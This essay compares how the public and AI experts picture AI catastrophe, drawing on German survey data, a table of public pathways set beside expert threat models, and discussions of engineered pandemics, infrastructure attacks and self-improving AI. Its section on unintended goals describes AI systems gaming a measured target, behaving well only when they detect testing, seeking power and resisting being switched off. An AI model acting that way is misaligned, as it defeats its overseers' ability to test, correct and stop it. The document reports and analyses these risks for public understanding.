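Both groups thought AI was more likely not to destroy humanity, but the experts were much surer. The public's average was almost exactly at the third point on the six-point scale, just on the unlikely side of the middle. The experts' average was between the first and second points. The two groups were much closer on criminal misuse, surveillance and job losses.

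Each participant saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts and 232 members of the public rated each one. If ratings of one statement vary about as much as ratings overall, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 28 points between the two groups. Only the gaps in likelihood for humanity's destruction (56 points), loss of control (42) and laziness (30) are larger than that.

Brauner and colleagues found their experts through their own academic networks and lists of recent authors, and 77 of the 119 came from Germany. Half had published five papers or fewer, and eleven said they had only basic knowledge of AI. A sample of safety researchers might have put the likelihood of destruction well above the public's figure.

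Another result suggests that people didn't take the most extreme statement entirely literally. When asked how positive or negative each development would be if it came true, the public rated "AI destroys humanity" at −43 on average, which is less negative than AI supervising private life (−51) or criminal misuse (−66). Hardly anyone can believe that surveillance is worse than human extinction. Some people may have answered quickly or treated the statement as a joke, and others may have found it too remote to feel strongly about. The experts also rated criminal misuse (−92) as worse than the end of humanity (−81).

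Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that brief statements like these capture emotional reactions more than considered judgements. The study shows that members of the public find "AI destroys humanity" easier to believe than academics do, but not what either group imagined happening.

### The pathways side by side

The table below sets each public pathway beside the expert threat model it most resembles. The public figures come from surveys with very different questions, so they can't be used to rank the pathways. Some of the expert models draw on Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, which describes scenarios in which AI makes civilisation more fragile, gives a bad value system total control or worsens a war.

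| Public pathway | How common it is among the public | Expert counterpart | Shared steps | Step usually missing from the public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot uprising | 19% of Americans chose "take over the world" from a list in 2020; belief in a robot army is unmeasured | Loss of control | AI stops obeying, and people can't stop it | How it acquired the wrong goals, and how it acts without a body |
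| AI launches nuclear weapons | Unmeasured | False warnings, or bad advice in a crisis | A machine's output leads to a launch within minutes | The officers and leaders who trust the machine |
| Mass unemployment | 57% of Britons expect widespread unemployment and 22% expect unrest; collapse is unmeasured | Gradual disempowerment | Firms replace workers, and wages fall | Governments stop needing citizens, so the loss becomes permanent |
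| Surveillance | 76% of Americans are concerned about government surveillance; permanent dictatorship is unmeasured | AI-enabled authoritarian rule | AI watches everyone and identifies critics | Soldiers and officials can no longer refuse orders |
| Manipulation and fakes | 63% of Americans are very concerned about deepfakes; collapse is unmeasured | Mass persuasion and loss of shared facts | False material spreads, and people stop trusting evidence | Why society can't recover |
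| Dependence | 22% of Americans who rate AI's risks as high | Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment | People hand over tasks and decisions | Institutions' incentives change even if people keep their skills |
| Misuse | 52% of Americans are more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous agents | Engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure | Someone who wants to do harm gets help from AI | What AI lets them do that they couldn't do before |

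The public versions tend to leave out either how the catastrophe begins or how it ends. The uprising scenario has a vivid climax but no explanation of why the machines rebel. The unemployment and surveillance scenarios begin realistically but often stop at a serious harm from which a country might recover.

Public accounts are less detailed than expert ones partly because of how researchers collect them. Experts can explain each step in a paper, while survey respondents have a text box and perhaps 30 seconds. Even AI researchers give little detail under those conditions. Many of those Karanam studied wrote about misuse, but few described who would do what, and one wrote only of fearing a powerful tool "in the wrong hands".

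### Four expert pathways that people seldom describe

Expert work prominently features systems with unintended goals, AI that speeds up AI research, engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure. None of the main public surveys has a separate code for any of these as an AI pathway, so nobody has counted exactly how often people volunteer them. Answers that mention them may have been coded under broader categories such as "AI taking over" or "bad uses".

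**Unintended goals.** In films, machines often rebel because they hate people or want to be free. The expert version doesn't require the machine to have feelings. Developers train a system by rewarding results they can measure, and the measure rarely matches exactly what they want. Suppose a hospital rewards an AI system for shortening the waiting list. The system could do this by helping more patients get treated, but also by finding excuses to remove people from the list.

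Testers might notice this and correct it. The danger grows if the system can detect testing, because it could then behave well only in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, states that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Specialists then argue that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them, and resist being switched off, whatever it was trained to do. They call this "instrumental convergence".

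Many AI researchers accept the first part of this argument but doubt the last. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 54% of respondents called the problem of getting AI to do what people really want "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field". But of 11 traits that leading AI systems might have by 2043, the typical researcher rated only power-seeking as less likely than not.

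**AI speeding up AI research.** If AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can help build a better AI, which can then do the research faster still. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation doubles the speed of research. The next takes six months, then three, then one and a half, so any number of generations would fit into two years. But if each generation is also twice as hard to develop as the last, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra speed, and every generation takes 12 months.

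The disagreement is largely about whether further progress gets harder more quickly than AI gets better at achieving it. Experiments that need scarce chips or a lot of time could also slow the loop, however clever the system is. In 2023, Grace's team asked researchers about the argument that such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

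A fast self-improvement loop would make other pathways more dangerous by leaving less time to notice an unintended goal, pass a law or find new work for people, though it wouldn't kill anyone by itself. The public doesn't seem to find self-improving AI far-fetched. The Germans in Brauner's study gave "AI can optimise itself" a likelihood of 45, almost the same as "AI destroys many jobs".

**Engineered pandemics.** In this scenario, a person starts the catastrophe, and AI supplies knowledge they lack. Biological weapons have been hard to make partly because they require rare expertise. If AI can replace some of that expertise, more people could attempt to make them, including people undeterred by the danger to themselves. A disease could then spread around the world without further help from AI.

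Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, but the report says it is difficult to assess how much these barriers still hold people back. Many people already think of pandemics as a cause of extinction, but they seldom mention that AI could play a part in one.

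**Attacks on infrastructure.** Power grids, water systems and hospitals run on software that contains mistakes. AI can find those mistakes much faster than people can. In one competition cited in the safety report, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An attacker could use such vulnerabilities to shut down a single company for ransom. In a catastrophe, several essential systems would fail at once, and each would be harder to repair because they depend on one another. Hospitals need power, engineers need telephones, and water pumps need electricity and operators.

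Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix the mistakes first. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain which side will benefit more. Attackers need only one way in, but defenders have access to their own systems and can prepare backups. Even a blackout lasting weeks would be far less severe than human extinction.

These pathways can also combine, because a system with unintended goals could carry out a cyberattack itself. The safety report stated in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, though it drew on evidence published before December 2025. By July, Bengio was more guarded, citing growing evidence of deceptive behaviour and saying science couldn't guarantee that AI wouldn't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

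### Whether September's warnings changed the pictures

The warnings of September 2026, including Jacob Coxon's reference to self-improving superintelligence, could have introduced people to a new pathway to catastrophe or just made them more worried about the one they already pictured.

Awareness rose by ten points after December 2025 on the Existential Risk Observatory's open-ended question, the closest thing to a before-and-after measure. But the two surveys are too far apart to isolate the effect of September's headlines, and the Observatory counts the word "robots" the same as a full explanation of AI improving itself.

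In Quinnipiac University's poll at the end of September, misuse still came out ahead of autonomous agents, which suggests that any change was limited, though there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Repeating Pew's 2025 question with the same codebook would be a better test, because it would show whether answers about control had become more common and whether they now included more steps.

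### Is the gap just public ignorance?

In 2023, 55% of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace's team said that people's concerns about future risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The German results partly fit that view, because academics who work on AI thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity.

But the two groups agree about much else, and ignorance can't explain that agreement. Across the 71 German statements, the experts' and the public's average likelihood ratings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Misuse, false information and jobs are among the main concerns of both ordinary Americans and AI researchers, thousands of whom worry about misuse.

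It is also unclear whether knowing more would make people more or less worried. Learning more about machine learning might bring someone closer to the typical academic, who doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, while reading more about AI safety might bring them closer to the specialists, who take the possibility more seriously. Field found that 63% of experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that those least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. This could be because the arguments persuade people who read them, or equally because people who are already worried are more likely to read them.

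Lack of knowledge explains some errors, such as the belief that AI needs a body to do physical harm. It may also explain why people leave out steps such as an AI learning unintended goals in training, which are hard to guess without knowing how AI systems are made. People can have these gaps in their account of how harm would happen and still be right that it is possible.

### The assumptions in expert scenarios

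Expert accounts also have gaps. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, looking for undefended assumptions. They found that many treat AI and humans as rivals, measuring machines by whether they can beat people. Some link the loss of control to AI becoming conscious, and assume that consciousness will emerge as performance improves. In others, AI surpasses humans suddenly, with little indication of what the warning signs would be.

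Hardly any of the papers discuss what such a future would need, including chips, data centres, investment and political support. Bareis and colleagues also distrust the precise-looking probabilities in this literature, which can make guesses look like measurements. One paper, for example, suggests that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of a catastrophe to roughly 0.05%.

Some of these assumptions would be familiar to anyone who has seen *The Terminator*. Both the public and part of the expert literature describe a conscious machine that competes with humanity and suddenly overtakes it.

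The criticism is strongest against papers that make consciousness the turning point. It is weaker against the argument about unintended goals, which does not require the system to be conscious. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers found in two databases in September 2024, although it acknowledges that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The best-known account of gradual disempowerment appeared a few months later and is mostly about economics and politics. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND likewise spent much of its time on physical obstacles.

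Many of the papers assume, without defending the assumption, that companies will keep getting the chips they need. They may be right, but Bareis and colleagues show that readers should want evidence for that step before they accept the conclusion. It is also fair to ask for such evidence from someone who expects job losses to bring down society.

### Common worries and severe ones

Few researchers put extinction first, but people who take it seriously can reply that the number of people who worry about something doesn't measure how bad it would be. Airline passengers probably complain about delays far more often than crashes, but it doesn't follow that airlines should spend more on punctuality than on safety.

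A crude calculation also shows that a danger ranked last in every survey can deserve more attention than one ranked above it. If one danger has a 50% chance of killing 100,000 people and another has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion, multiplying probability by deaths gives 50,000 for the first and 80 million for the second.

The reply is right about what surveys of worry can show, but the calculation depends heavily on the 1% figure. Grace's team cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the question was asked. If the 1% were a million times too high, the second danger's expected deaths would fall from 80 million to 80, far below the first danger's 50,000. Researchers with technical training may be less easily swayed, but their answers also vary with the wording.

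Researchers can gather evidence about individual steps toward a catastrophe more easily than they can reliably estimate the probability of the whole sequence. They can test whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, whether it helps a novice with dangerous laboratory work, and how much it speeds up the development of its successor. These tests wouldn't settle how likely extinction is, but they could show which of the pathways experts describe are becoming more feasible.
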